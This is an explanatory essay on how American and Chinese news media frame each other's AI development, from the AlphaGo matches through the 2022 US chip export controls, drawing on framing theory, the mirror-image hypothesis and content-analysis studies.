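# How US and Chinese news media portray each other's AI development

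## Frames, mirror images and the two press systems

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each country's news media follow the other's progress closely. American outlets often cover Chinese AI as the advance of a rival or a danger to American security. Chinese outlets, especially those the Communist Party controls, often cover American AI policy as an effort to hold China back. This pattern took shape after 2016 and has continued through the major stories since, including American limits on selling advanced chips to China, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, accusations that Chinese companies copied American models, and calls in 2026 to slow AI development.

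Critics of this coverage often claim that the US and Chinese portrayals mirror each other, and that framing AI as a race between the two countries leaves less room to discuss shared dangers and how the countries might address them together. Testing either claim requires defining "race story" and "mirror image" and knowing whose views a given newspaper carries.

### What a frame is

Media scholars use the word "frame" for the angle from which someone tells a story. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives a widely adopted definition. To frame something is to select some aspects of reality and make them salient (noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience) in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement, a remedy, or several of these. The paper's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news, in which reporters picked out civil wars as problems,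 named communist rebels as the cause, judged them as atheistic aggressors, and presented American support for the other side as the solution.

In the invented headline "Washington weighs tighter chip curbs as state-backed Chinese AI labs close in on US", the problem is a shrinking American lead, the cause is Chinese state money, and the remedy is a limit on chip sales. The judgement is harder to spot because it is in the verb "close in on", which presents a Chinese gain as an American loss. Entman thought a frame's omissions were as important as what it includes, and this headline omits the possibility that the labs on both sides are building systems they cannot fully control.

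The same event fits other frames. Suppose a Chinese lab has released a strong model and the US government is considering new limits on chip sales.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | The American lead is shrinking | Chinese labs are catching up | Second place is a defeat | Go faster, or slow the rival |
| Threat | China could use the model against American security, business or values | The ambitions of the Chinese state | The other country is dangerous | Restrict and defend |
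| Containment | China's development meets obstruction | American politicians who want to stay on top | The limits are unjust | Lift them, or become self-reliant |
| Shared risk | Powerful models could do great harm in both countries | Labs everywhere build faster than they can test | Recklessness is wrong, whoever is reckless | Test and restrain the technology |
| Cooperation | Neither government can manage the danger alone | Too little contact between them | Joint action is responsible | Talks and common rules |

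Journalists mix these frames freely. Entman allowed for this, noting that one sentence can perform several of the four framing functions and that a text need not perform all of them. An American reporter could describe Britain overtaking the United States in some branch of AI as a race without presenting Britain as a threat, though the two frames are easy to confuse.

Wording of this kind can change decisions. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. However, those respondents had little besides the question to go on, while newspaper readers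 have their own beliefs. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. Counting newspaper stories about an AI race therefore does not show what readers take from them, which needs separate study.

### What counts as a race frame

Researchers who count race stories need a rule for borderline cases. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) presents software designed to find passages that describe AI development as a competition between governments or companies. The software was trained on articles marked by human annotators, whose guide was written with help from analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

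Under these rules, a sentence about a "great power rivalry focusing on technological supremacy" counts, as does a report that the Chinese company iFlyTek often beats Facebook, DeepMind and IBM in speech-processing competitions. The statement that China is "outpacing" other countries in 5G, the mobile-network standard, also counts, although it names only one country's progress, because outpacing implies a gain relative to others. "US-China trade war is making china stronger" does not count, since the conflict is not about AI. Ghosh and Loustaunau also exclude a sentence about a company that "finds itself under fire, besieged by a U.S. effort" to win over allies, reasoning that it describes what one actor does and entails neither competition nor relative advantage.

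That last exclusion greatly affects how Chinese coverage scores. A story about Washington restricting a Chinese company has an attacker and a target but no contest, so a newspaper could print many complaints about chip limits and still score close to zero on this measure. Race and containment therefore have to be counted separately. The scheme is also broader than the race frame in the table above, because it includes rivalry between companies. In one passage marked as a frame, a television commentator puts Amazon "ahead of everybody else", and another passage is about robots in an actual competition.

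The articles, all in English and dated from 2012 to 2019, came from Reuters, Defense One, Foreign Affairs and the LexisNexis database. Of the 14,072 that mentioned AI, 942 contained the frame, or about one in fifteen. Because a passing mention of AI was enough to include an article, this small share is a poor guide to how often journalists use the race frame when writing about China's AI.

Two annotators working independently agreed on 97% of articles and 87% of paragraphs. But the frame appears in only about 7% of paragraphs, and two people marking paragraphs at random at that rate would also agree on about 87% of them. If Ghosh and Loustaunau were reporting plain percentage agreement, the paragraph figure is no better than chance. Their best software offers some reassurance, since it found 87% of the paragraphs that annotators had marked and about three quarters of the paragraphs it flagged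 were correct, which would be hard to do if the labels were mostly noise. Still, judgements about whole articles look more reliable than judgements about single paragraphs.

### Where the mirror image comes from

The idea that rivals see each other in matching terms goes back to "The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations", a 1961 article by Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Moscow-born psychologist at Cornell University. Bronfenbrenner spoke Russian, and in 1960 he travelled in the Soviet Union and talked with ordinary people. They told him five things about America that Americans also believed about the Soviet Union: that the other side was the aggressor, that its government exploited and deceived its people, that the people did not really support their government, that the government could not be trusted, and that its policy bordered on madness.

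Bronfenbrenner based this observation on conversations he had as a foreign visitor with people living under censorship, without a sample or questionnaire. He went further and argued that people tend to sort others, including whole societies, into good and bad, that they then see every further trait in a way that fits the verdict, and that the verdict is very hard to change afterwards. In his account, stress and outside threat strengthen this habit, and the pictures match because the same mental process is at work on both sides. But the pictures would also match, without any distortion, if the two governments really did behave alike towards each other. They would match too if both press systems took their cue from hostile officials.

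*Young Trees* (1983) reprints an anecdote of Bronfenbrenner's that illustrates the mechanism. He showed American fifth and sixth graders his photographs of Russian roads lined with young trees and asked why the trees were there. One child thought they stopped people seeing what went on beyond the road, and another thought they made work for prisoners. Asked about trees along American roads, the children talked about shade and dust. They attributed different motives to the same fact depending on the country. Journalists can likewise describe a subsidy for chip factories as investment when their own country pays it and as "state-backed" competition when the other country does.

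The political scientist Robert Jervis similarly argued that government decision-makers tend to fit new information into the images they already hold. The more ambiguous the information, the more they rely on those images. Claims about what a rival's AI can do are often very ambiguous.

The term has a second use that can mislead. Among intelligence officers, to "mirror-image" an adversary is to assume that he thinks as you do. Defense One (2015) described the warning against this as a maxim that American officers share with Vladimir Putin, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* urged American diplomats to avoid the mistake as they entered nuclear arms talks with Moscow. The sense that matters for the press is Bronfenbrenner's, in which rivals each see the other as different from themselves, and worse, in the same ways.

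By 1967 other researchers were testing the idea, as Eckhardt and White (1967) did for Kennedy and Khrushchev in *A test of the mirror-image hypothesis*. A test on AI coverage has to separate three questions that the metaphor conflates.

Entman's four elements give a way to check whether the two portrayals have the same content. An American threat story and a Chinese containment story may mirror each other in one element, the judgement that the other side is the aggressor, and differ in the other three. For example, the American story may support tighter chip limits and the Chinese story their removal.

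The Nation's *The Balance of Blame* (1960) described the Cold War as a loop in which an act by one side aggravates the other, whose reaction then aggravates the first. News coverage may work like that, but similarity alone doesn't prove it. Journalists in two countries can use the same sporting language without reading each other, and a Chinese commentary that rebuts an American charge of copying is a reply even if it looks nothing like the charge. Dates and quotations can show whether one side's coverage responds to the other's.

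The similar form of the two countries' portrayals doesn't show whether they are equally accurate. The pupil who thought of prisoners was presumably wrong about the trees, but the Soviet Union did have labour camps. Claims about chips, models and motives need checking one at a time, and either country's press could prove more accurate on a given claim.

Displacement, the possibility that the race story crowds out the story of shared danger, is a separate question that needs testing on readers as well as texts.

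### Who publishes the coverage

Most American coverage comes from private companies funded by subscriptions and advertising. They include newspapers such as the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*, and broadcasters such as CNN, Fox News and NBC. No government office approves their stories. Many of the stories come from wire services, notably the Associated Press, Bloomberg and London-based Reuters. Because hundreds of outlets reprint the same wire story, a raw count of articles can make one editor's wording look like a national consensus.

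A press that is independent of the government can still report a narrow range of views. Entman pointed to the months before the 1991 Gulf War, when American politicians tacitly agreed not to argue for a negotiated settlement between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists covered the dispute over whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, with war likely later, and did not treat other views as newsworthy. Similarly, if American politicians argue only about how tightly to restrict chips, reporters can cover that argument fairly and still leave out every other remedy.

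China's most authoritative news outlets belong to the party-state. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, Xinhua is the state news agency, and CCTV is the state broadcaster. *Global Times* is a nationalist tabloid from the *People's Daily* group, and *China Daily* is the main English-language newspaper. Editors at all of them work under Party direction.

The most formal statements on foreign affairs often carry the byline Zhong Sheng, a pseudonym. The characters mean the tolling of a bell and sound like a phrase for "voice of China". The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, lists it among more than a dozen such *People's Daily* bylines, most of them puns on the body or purpose behind them. These names let powerful departments state an official position and signal their authority to others in the Party. According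 to China Policy's *tolling of the bell*, a staff writer or a Party writing group may draft a Zhong Sheng article, but the viewpoint should have approval at every level. A Zhong Sheng commentary is therefore good evidence of the official line on a subject, but not of any individual Chinese journalist's opinion.

One such article, which the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *China-US* summary quotes, came from a series on relations with the United States and was not specifically about AI. It is almost a textbook example of the containment frame. According to the article, some American politicians are trying every method "to contain China's development" (the problem), Cold War thinking and ideological prejudice drive them (the cause), and China stands on the correct side of history (the judgement). The only remedy it offers is for China to stay calm and confident.

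Observers describe the tone of these commentaries differently. China Policy finds it admonishing. Hemant Adlakha, chairing a seminar of the Institute of Chinese Studies (2025), called it soft and calibrated compared with official Party documents, and added that scholars have paid the genre little attention. The seminar report also describes the articles as aimed at several audiences at once, and the 2025 commentaries on tariffs fit that description. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that they cited American experts and the history of the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, and read this partly as an attempt to influence debate inside the United States.

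China also has commercial media, such as the business magazine Caixin, the technology site 36Kr and the specialist AI outlets QbitAI and Jiqizhixin. They depend on readers and advertisers, and the AI outlets devote much of their coverage to model releases, test scores and funding rounds, including American ones. Censorship limits what they can publish, and Chinese rules largely reserve original political reporting for state outlets, so a commercial site's story about a dispute with Washington may be republished from Xinhua.

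The *South China Morning Post* fits neither group. It is an English-language daily in Hong Kong with a large foreign readership, and foreign journalists often rely on it for news of Chinese technology. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, has owned it since 2016 and develops some of China's leading AI models, so the paper regularly reports on its owner's products and American competitors.

### Why English-language outlets mislead

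*China Daily*'s editors choose stories and arguments largely for foreign readers. The China Media Project describes the paper as an external propaganda organ and considers its publisher, the State Council Information Office, essentially the same office as the Party's Central Propaganda Department. Researchers who do not read Chinese can most easily compare American newspapers with *China Daily* or the English edition of *Global Times*. But if they rely on *China Daily*, they may find a great deal about American containment or China's wish to cooperate, because that is the message for foreigners, and learn little about what people in China read.

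An article's language alone does not show whether it was written for readers in China or abroad, either. The China Project's *People's Daily attacks 'arrogant' America, dials up rhetoric* traces one commentary under the Zhong Sheng byline, which ran in Chinese on page three of *People's Daily*. Xinhua republished it prominently, and a CCTV newsreader read long extracts on the main evening bulletin. It reached a mass audience in China, but another commentary with the same byline may have been written chiefly for Washington. It therefore matters where a Chinese media article ran, in which language, and who republished it.

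## 2016 to 2021: how the race story took hold

### A game of Go and a government plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London lab DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game played in China for more than two thousand years. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who invests in Chinese AI companies, wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the match, while most Americans barely noticed it. In May 2017 DeepMind took AlphaGo to the Chinese town of Wuzhen, where it beat Ke Jie, the world's best player and a celebrity in China at 19. Fewer people in China could watch this match, and China Digital Times, a site that publishes leaked censorship orders, printed an instruction forbidding Chinese websites to stream it live.

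Two months later, on 20 July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of making China the world's major centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan itself used the race frame, calling AI a new focus of international competition and noting that the major developed countries already had strategies for it. It also listed risks, such as lost jobs and invasions of privacy. *A(rtificial) I(mages)*, Martin's student dissertation on American coverage, points out that the plan is mainly concerned with the economy. One of the plan's tasks, however, is to strengthen military technology.

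The *New York Times* reported the plan under the headline "Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030". Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told the paper that Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo, which an American-owned company had built, was a sort of Sputnik moment for China. The Soviet launch of the first artificial satellite in October 1957 had shocked the American government into spending far more on science. Kai-Fu Lee made the same comparison in his book.

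American writers soon applied the phrase to their own country as well. Martin found it in three *New York Times* articles from 2017 to 2019, and in one of them the writer urged Americans to respond as they had in 1957, with a sharp rise in government spending on science. Commentators in each country were saying that the other had jumped ahead. The two sides agreed more that their own country was behind than that the rival was wicked, and the belief that one's country is behind helps people who want more money for research.

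Headlines about an "arms race" followed. *Wired* ran one in August 2017, the *Wall Street Journal* published "The New Arms Race in AI" in March 2018, and a Bloomberg video in November 2018 was titled "China Is Winning a New Global Arms Race". That month the researchers Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Google results for "AI arms race" had grown from fewer than 300 before 2016 to more than 50,000. Google's result counts are rough, but error probably doesn't explain so large a change. Technology companies also promoted the story, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. In a Democratic presidential debate in late 2019, Andrew Yang said that America was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now".

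### How often the race frame appeared

*Mainframes* (2020), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opens by quoting all three headlines and asking how well they represented elite opinion. The researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs* between 2012 and 2019 for the race frame. They called it "competition" and, like Ghosh and Loustaunau, included rivalry between companies. The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015 and then fell. The researchers took this fall as a sign that reporting on AI had become more varied.

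They also recorded whether a writer used the frame to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change, or to criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose. Motivation and criticism appeared more in Defense One, which mixes news with opinion, than in Reuters. In the United States, calls for change that used the frame came mostly from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, they came mostly from the French and Russian governments. China's absence from that list may mean little, since none of the three outlets is Chinese.

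In *Foreign Policy*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) quoted Yang's remark in order to reject it. They accepted that China had real strengths in AI, but called the arms race framing "both wrong and counterproductive" and argued for a mix of competition and cooperation. A keyword search for "AI arms race" would still count their article as a race story, along with Yang's speech.

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, ran such a search on a much larger scale. Of 7.9 million English-language articles from 325 American sources in LexisNexis, dated 2012 to 2020, they kept the 125,567 that mentioned AI. They counted an article towards the competition frame if AI appeared within 20 characters, or about three words, of a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "Sputnik". Separate word lists identified three other frames: "killer robots" (weapons that choose their own targets),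 "world without work" (machines that take people's jobs) and "economic gold rush" (the wealth that AI may create).

| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three together. More than two fifths of its occurrences fell in 2020, but its share that year was almost exactly its nine-year average of 1.4%. As in the first study, the share had peaked in 2015. It then dropped and levelled off. Americans could read many more race stories in 2020 than in 2015 because AI coverage of every kind had grown.

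Imbrie and colleagues tentatively suggest that tougher language in specialist foreign-policy outlets before 2015 encouraged general outlets to converge on the competition frame, but that frame's level share only weakly supports this. The evidence is stronger that the killer robots frame faded after being almost as common as competition in 2015. Of the four frames, it is the closest to a shared-risk frame, because its word list included "threat to humanity" and "existential risk". In the *New York Times*, it still appeared more often than competition over the whole period, with 121 occurrences against 105.

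The totals are probably too low. To check their search, Imbrie and colleagues read 250 of the articles in which the program had found no frame, and judged that it had missed six. At that rate, the program would have missed about 2,900 articles in the whole collection, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found, though with only six cases the real figure could be much lower or higher. Either way, the great majority of articles that mention AI contain none of these frames, and many of them are financial reports or advertisements in which AI is a selling point.

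Many of the competition stories in the CSET counts have nothing to do with China. PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, supplied 509 of the 1,702 occurrences, or three in ten. Google is the organisation that competition articles mention most, and foreign governments make up only 1.4% of the organisations in them. LexisNexis also lacks the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*, two papers that politicians in Washington read closely. The counts show that competition was a familiar way to write about AI by 2020, but not how much of that writing was about a race between countries.

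### Five pictures of China in the *New York Times*

Martin's dissertation instead examines a small number of articles that are certainly about China. The *New York Times* ran 57 articles that mentioned both AI and China between the publication of the Chinese plan in July 2017 and President Trump's executive order on AI in February 2019. Martin selected the 29 that dealt with China's AI ambitions, the American approach to AI or the control of future technologies, closely read their wording, and identified five "constructions" of China.

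The first construction is dystopian and appears in ten articles. In one, China "is building a high-tech authoritarian future" out of cameras and code. The second portrays China as a cheat. Six articles describe intellectual property theft, and six, including some of the same ones, describe pressure on American companies to hand over technology for access to the Chinese market. Four present China's progress as a threat to the US-led world order, as in the headline "China's Technology Ambitions Could Upset the Global Trade Order". The other two constructions are the race itself, which writers described in Cold War language, and the idea that China was winning it, which nine articles suggest. One pointed out that the Chinese search company Baidu had software that matched human speech recognition two years before Microsoft did.

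Martin notes that one article reported China had an estimated 200 million surveillance cameras, four times as many as the United States. China also has about four times as many people, so the number of cameras per head was about the same. Martin also found that six articles discussed surveillance by the Chinese state, while only two mentioned Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies in 2013.

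Some of Martin's other readings are strained. The *New York Times* reported that human rights groups "worry" that the Chinese government will abuse its new tools, and Martin treats "will be abused" as a statement of certainty. The dissertation acknowledges as a limitation that one person's judgement determined which articles were selected. A reporter may also have had good reason to think China's use of facial recognition oppressive, since by 2018 the police in Xinjiang, in China's far west, were using it to watch the Uyghur minority.

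Martin argues that the five constructions "enabled and justified" American policy, including the trade war with China, but does not claim that they caused it. The articles do not fit the trade war claim well. Several criticised Trump's tariffs and complained that Washington had no AI strategy and spent too little on research. In Entman's terms, the remedy in these race stories was aimed at the American government. Writers who think China is winning may simply want America to copy China's spending, rather than impose the restrictions that writers who think China cheats tend to want.

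### Differences between American papers

Not every American newspaper covered China as the *New York Times* did. In *Digital technology races between China and the US*, Xie and Jiang (2025) assigned one of four frames to each of 2,106 reports on Chinese digital technology from the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They give their period as 2016 to 2023, but their yearly figures for 2016 to 2020 add up to all 2,106 reports, so the results seem to cover only those five years. AI was one of eight search topics, which also included 5G and cloud computing.

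| Frame | *New York Times* (1,019 reports) | *Wall Street Journal* (1,087 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 38.9% | 56.6% |
| Threat | 27.3% | 23.1% |
| Confrontation (trade and technology disputes) | 26.9% | 17.0% |
| Cooperation | 7.0% | 3.3% |

Competition was the most common theme in both papers, by a much wider margin in the *Journal*. Here too, much of it was commercial. Xie and Jiang classified 396 reports, about two fifths of the competition group, as market rivalry between multinational companies, and most of those ran in the *Journal*. Threat stories in both papers were mainly about cybersecurity and personal data. Intellectual property theft, which is prominent in Martin's articles, was the main theme of only 59 reports. Cooperation was rare, and only 12 of more than 2,000 reports were about countries working together on technology policy.

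Coverage rose from 136 reports in 2016 to 678 in 2019, then fell to 487. The tone hardly changed. About two thirds of the *Times* reports and 83% of the *Journal* reports were neutral, and the yearly shifts between positive, neutral and negative were small enough to be chance in the *Journal* and nearly so in the *Times*. Similarly, CSET found that the volume of coverage grew much faster than the share of race stories.

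Xie and Jiang nevertheless see a hardening "techno-nationalism" in the coverage. They argue that even neutral reports are a strategic tool, because the choice of topics and background conveys a view of China. That is possible, and Entman would agree that selection matters. But if negative reports show bias and neutral reports show hidden bias, no set of articles could count against the theory. The figures by themselves support a milder conclusion, that two leading American papers wrote about Chinese technology mostly in a neutral tone and very rarely as a possible area of cooperation between the two countries.

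A Chinese study of other sciences helps show whether AI received special treatment. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Frame Analysis of Chinese Science and Technology Coverage in Mainstream American Newspapers*, collected 356 reports published from 2008 to 2024 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The reports covered nine subjects from an annual list of China's top ten science stories, and AI was not one of them. Clean energy and high-speed rail attracted the most coverage, much of it hostile. American reporters complained that high fares on the new trains left seats empty and later, after fares fell, that the trains were so full that travellers had to buy tickets from touts. Yang and Zhang conclude that the criticism continued whatever China did, although both complaints may have been true when reporters made them.

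The tone was different for six fields in which China could claim a world first or a world best, including quantum technology, supercomputers and spaceflight. Of the 135 reports on these fields, 102 dealt with the science and technology itself. Even so, the most common frame was technological competition between countries, which appeared 55 times, compared with 43 for explanations of the science. American reporters were applying the race frame to China's frontier science generally, including AI.

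Yang and Zhang also noticed a contradiction in Martin's articles. The three papers criticised the Chinese state for smothering science but urged Washington to support science more, as Beijing did. Yang and Zhang's main conclusion, that the coverage is rarely about science, is harder to accept because their tables are inconsistent. The overall table lists 77 reports that used a science frame, but the tables for the separate subjects add up to 137. On the larger figure, science would rank second, behind economics and ahead of politics.

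### A Washington paper and a Hong Kong paper

All of this research concerns what Americans read about China, or English-language news in general. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, compared a paper from each side, the *Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post*, across 3,055 texts. They combined reading by hand with a dictionary method, in which researchers list words and names that signal each theme and a program finds them in the articles. They also used named entity recognition, software that identifies the names of people, organisations and places, to see which themes tend to appear with which countries and companies. The automated analysis applies the same rules to every article, but like the CSET search it has trouble telling a claim from its rebuttal.

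The two newspapers agreed on what AI could do and how many uses it might have, but differed on risk and conflict. The *Washington Post* was more critical of AI, while the *South China Morning Post* presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. Nguyen and Hekman attribute the contrast to cultural differences.

The main contrast here is between a newspaper that worries about AI and one that expects prosperity from it. The *South China Morning Post* could be this optimistic without any hostility to American AI, so the two papers' views are not mirror images in Bronfenbrenner's sense.

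The Hong Kong paper is also a doubtful proxy for Chinese media. For most of these years its journalists worked under Hong Kong's own laws and without mainland censors, although the national security law that Beijing imposed in June 2020 made some subjects riskier. When Alibaba bought the paper, the company's vice-chairman, Joseph Tsai, said he wanted to give foreign readers an alternative to Western reporting on China. A favourable view of AI as an engine of growth fits that aim and the owner's business interests, but it might equally reflect a readership of investors. Xie and Jiang found a gap of nearly 18 percentage points in the use of the competition frame between two papers based in the same American city, so a difference between one American paper and one Hong Kong paper need not come from their countries. The comparison gives little evidence of what readers of *People's Daily* or viewers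 of CCTV learned about American AI.

### What party-state media said

Researchers have studied Chinese coverage of American AI much less. Yang and Zhang explain that Chinese scholars consider foreign press coverage of Chinese science an important topic and study American media the most. Nobody seems to have counted the frames in *People's Daily*, Xinhua or CCTV reports on American AI at a scale close to that of the CSET work. Individual articles show which frames party-state editors used, but not how often.

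China's official messages included offers of cooperation and admissions of weakness. In September 2018 state media published a letter from President Xi Jinping to the first World AI Conference in Shanghai, offering to work with other countries to develop AI and keep it secure. That year the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* also published a series, which CSET later translated, on 35 technologies that China depended on other countries to supply. Its writers worried that a cut in supplies from the United States, Japan or Europe could hurt strategic Chinese industries. The series began in April, days after Washington banned American companies from selling parts to the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, and chipmaking machines were among its first subjects.

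That same year, American headlines portrayed China as winning. The Chinese series treated the American power to cut off supplies as a threat, but attributed much of the problem to China itself. In a speech that June, the newspaper's editor-in-chief, Liu Yadong, said that people who boasted of China's technological lead were fooling the leadership, the public and themselves. In July, the website of *People's Daily* ran three commentaries that criticized boastful journalism and mocked "America is scared" headlines. Chinese websites evidently had their own race story, with China ahead, and party-state editors were trying to tone it down.

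Chinese state media had a reason to say less about the country's industrial plans, because American officials were citing them as grounds for tariffs. Reuters reported in June 2018 that Xinhua had mentioned "Made in China 2025", the best known of those plans, more than 140 times in Chinese in the first five months of the year and had then stopped. Chinese coverage was responding to American policy, and perhaps to American coverage as well. A study that looks only for matching language would miss this response, since Xinhua stopped using the term.

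The dispute over Huawei made the containment frame prominent. The Shenzhen-based company was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment and also designed AI chips. American officials argued that the Chinese government could use Huawei's 5G networks for spying. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which required American companies to get a licence to sell to it.

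In an editorial on the arrest, *China Daily* said that the United States was trying to contain Huawei "simply because the company is the point man for China's competitive technology companies". *Global Times* accused Washington of resorting to "a despicable rogue's approach" because it could not stop Huawei's advance in 5G. Both editorials were in English, for foreign readers.

In the American account the problem was espionage, while in these editorials it was persecution. American officials blamed the Communist Party's power over Chinese companies, and *Global Times* blamed American fear of losing. Each side considered the other the aggressor, but both accepted that Huawei was ahead in 5G. American papers used its lead to show the danger, and party-state papers used it to explain why the United States was attacking the company.

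Some Chinese reporting broke with the official tone. In May 2019 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told a group of Chinese journalists that buying a Huawei phone was not a test of patriotism, and he thanked the American companies that had helped his firm grow. His remarks circulated widely in China.

In May 2020 Washington extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment. *Global Times*, a party-state paper, then quoted an unnamed source who said Beijing was ready to restrict Apple, Qualcomm and Cisco and to stop buying aircraft from Boeing. The paper was presenting trade limits on a rival's companies as China's response, although party-state commentators had condemned such limits for years.

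## 2022 to 2024: chip controls and the first talks on shared risk

### The rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US government extended restrictions like those it had tried on Huawei to much of China's chip industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, began to require a licence to sell China the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputers, including those made in foreign factories with American equipment. It also restricted the machines China would need to make its own advanced chips, and would normally refuse a licence if a Chinese company owned the factory receiving them.

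The industry had expected part of this. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that a first round of restrictions had come to light on 1 September. These stopped the American designers Nvidia and AMD from selling China their best AI chips. Companies train large AI models on thousands of these chips at once, so the controls affected Chinese AI far more directly than the Huawei ban had.

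### How American outlets explained the controls

American officials justified the controls in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), saying that China used such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. One of them, Thea Rozman Kendler, also cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which the State Council had set in its 2017 plan.

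The other reason for the controls was the technology race with China. On 16 September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, and that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, records that the bureau referred to this remark in its public briefing on the new rules. The two reasons support different policies. A chip in a Chinese hospital does no harm if the aim is to keep chips out of weapons, but it could matter if the aim is the largest possible lead, because almost any Chinese gain would reduce that lead.

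American reporters were blunt about the intended effect of the chip controls. *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China’s Access to Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2022), published in The New York Times, opened by describing "a step aimed at crippling Beijing's ability to access critical technologies" used for everything from supercomputing to guiding weapons. The next sentence said Washington was trying to establish a "stranglehold" on advanced computing. The article also cited experts who thought these were the broadest export controls in a decade. AllSides (2022), a website that sorts news by political leaning, reprinted the first two sentences under the label "From the Left", so the hard language was not confined to papers on the right.

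Other outlets chose similar verbs. The Reuters report *U.S. aims to hobble China's chip industry with sweeping new export rules* (Nellis, Freifeld and Alper, 2022) described a bid to slow China's "technological and military advances". Fortune used "cripple", and a New York Times column of 20 October, *Biden Just Clobbered China’s Chip Industry* (Manjoo, 2022), treated the damage as done. In *Washington Raises Stakes in War on Chinese Technology*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an expert at the council compared the policy to the "Cold War playbook" and said it sought to freeze China's chipmaking at a backward stage.

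The *New York Times* returned to the subject on 13 October in *With New Crackdown, Biden Wages Global Campaign on Chinese Technology* (Swanson and Wong, 2022), which opened with the administration's plan to counter the Chinese military. The report also included criticism. Jessica Chen Weiss, a Cornell professor and former State Department official, warned that sanctions that divided America from its allies would weaken its efforts at deterrence. Others thought the controls should have come sooner. Both objections are about method and timing, and neither challenges the aim of restricting China. Entman saw the same narrow range of criticism in coverage before the Gulf War.

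### How party-state media described them

Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry, answered a reporter's question about the rules on 8 October. In the ministry's English version, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022* (2022), she said the United States was abusing export controls to "wantonly block and hobble Chinese enterprises" and maintain its "sci-tech hegemony". She said this would also hurt American companies and could not hold back China's development. She did not mention weapons or surveillance. American readers of AP's *China lashes out at latest US export controls on chips* saw a slightly harsher translation of the first phrase, "maliciously block and suppress".

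Party-state outlets repeated the charge for weeks. In *US' new chip export curbs seen as tech hegemony*, published in *China Daily* on 10 October, Ma (2022) quoted officials and experts who described a systematic push "to contain China's rise in technology". The article covers the harm to foreign chipmakers in some detail, including one consultant's estimate that strict enforcement could endanger up to 30% of some companies' revenue, but it omits the American government's military reasons. Other articles mentioned these reasons only to dismiss them. In *Say no to tech hegemony*, published in the magazine *Beijing Review*, Lan (2022) wrote of "so-called national security concerns", and the *China Daily* editorial *Building technology wall imprisons US itself* (2022) used the same words the next month.

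These articles were in English for foreign readers, but the Chinese edition of *Global Times* made much the same argument on 28 October. Watching America, a site that translates foreign commentary, published the editorial as Global Times' *Facing the ‘Dark Skies and Mountainous Terrain’ of American Technological Hegemony* (2022). The headline borrows from the Song dynasty poet Lu You, whose traveller thinks the road has run out among the hills and then comes upon a village. According to the editorial, the United States used security as a pretext for "suppression and containment" and was willing to hurt its own companies and allies to stay on top. *Global Times* called technological competition itself benign but accused Washington of turning it into a weapon. It proposed more cooperation with other countries and was certain that the American attempt could not succeed.

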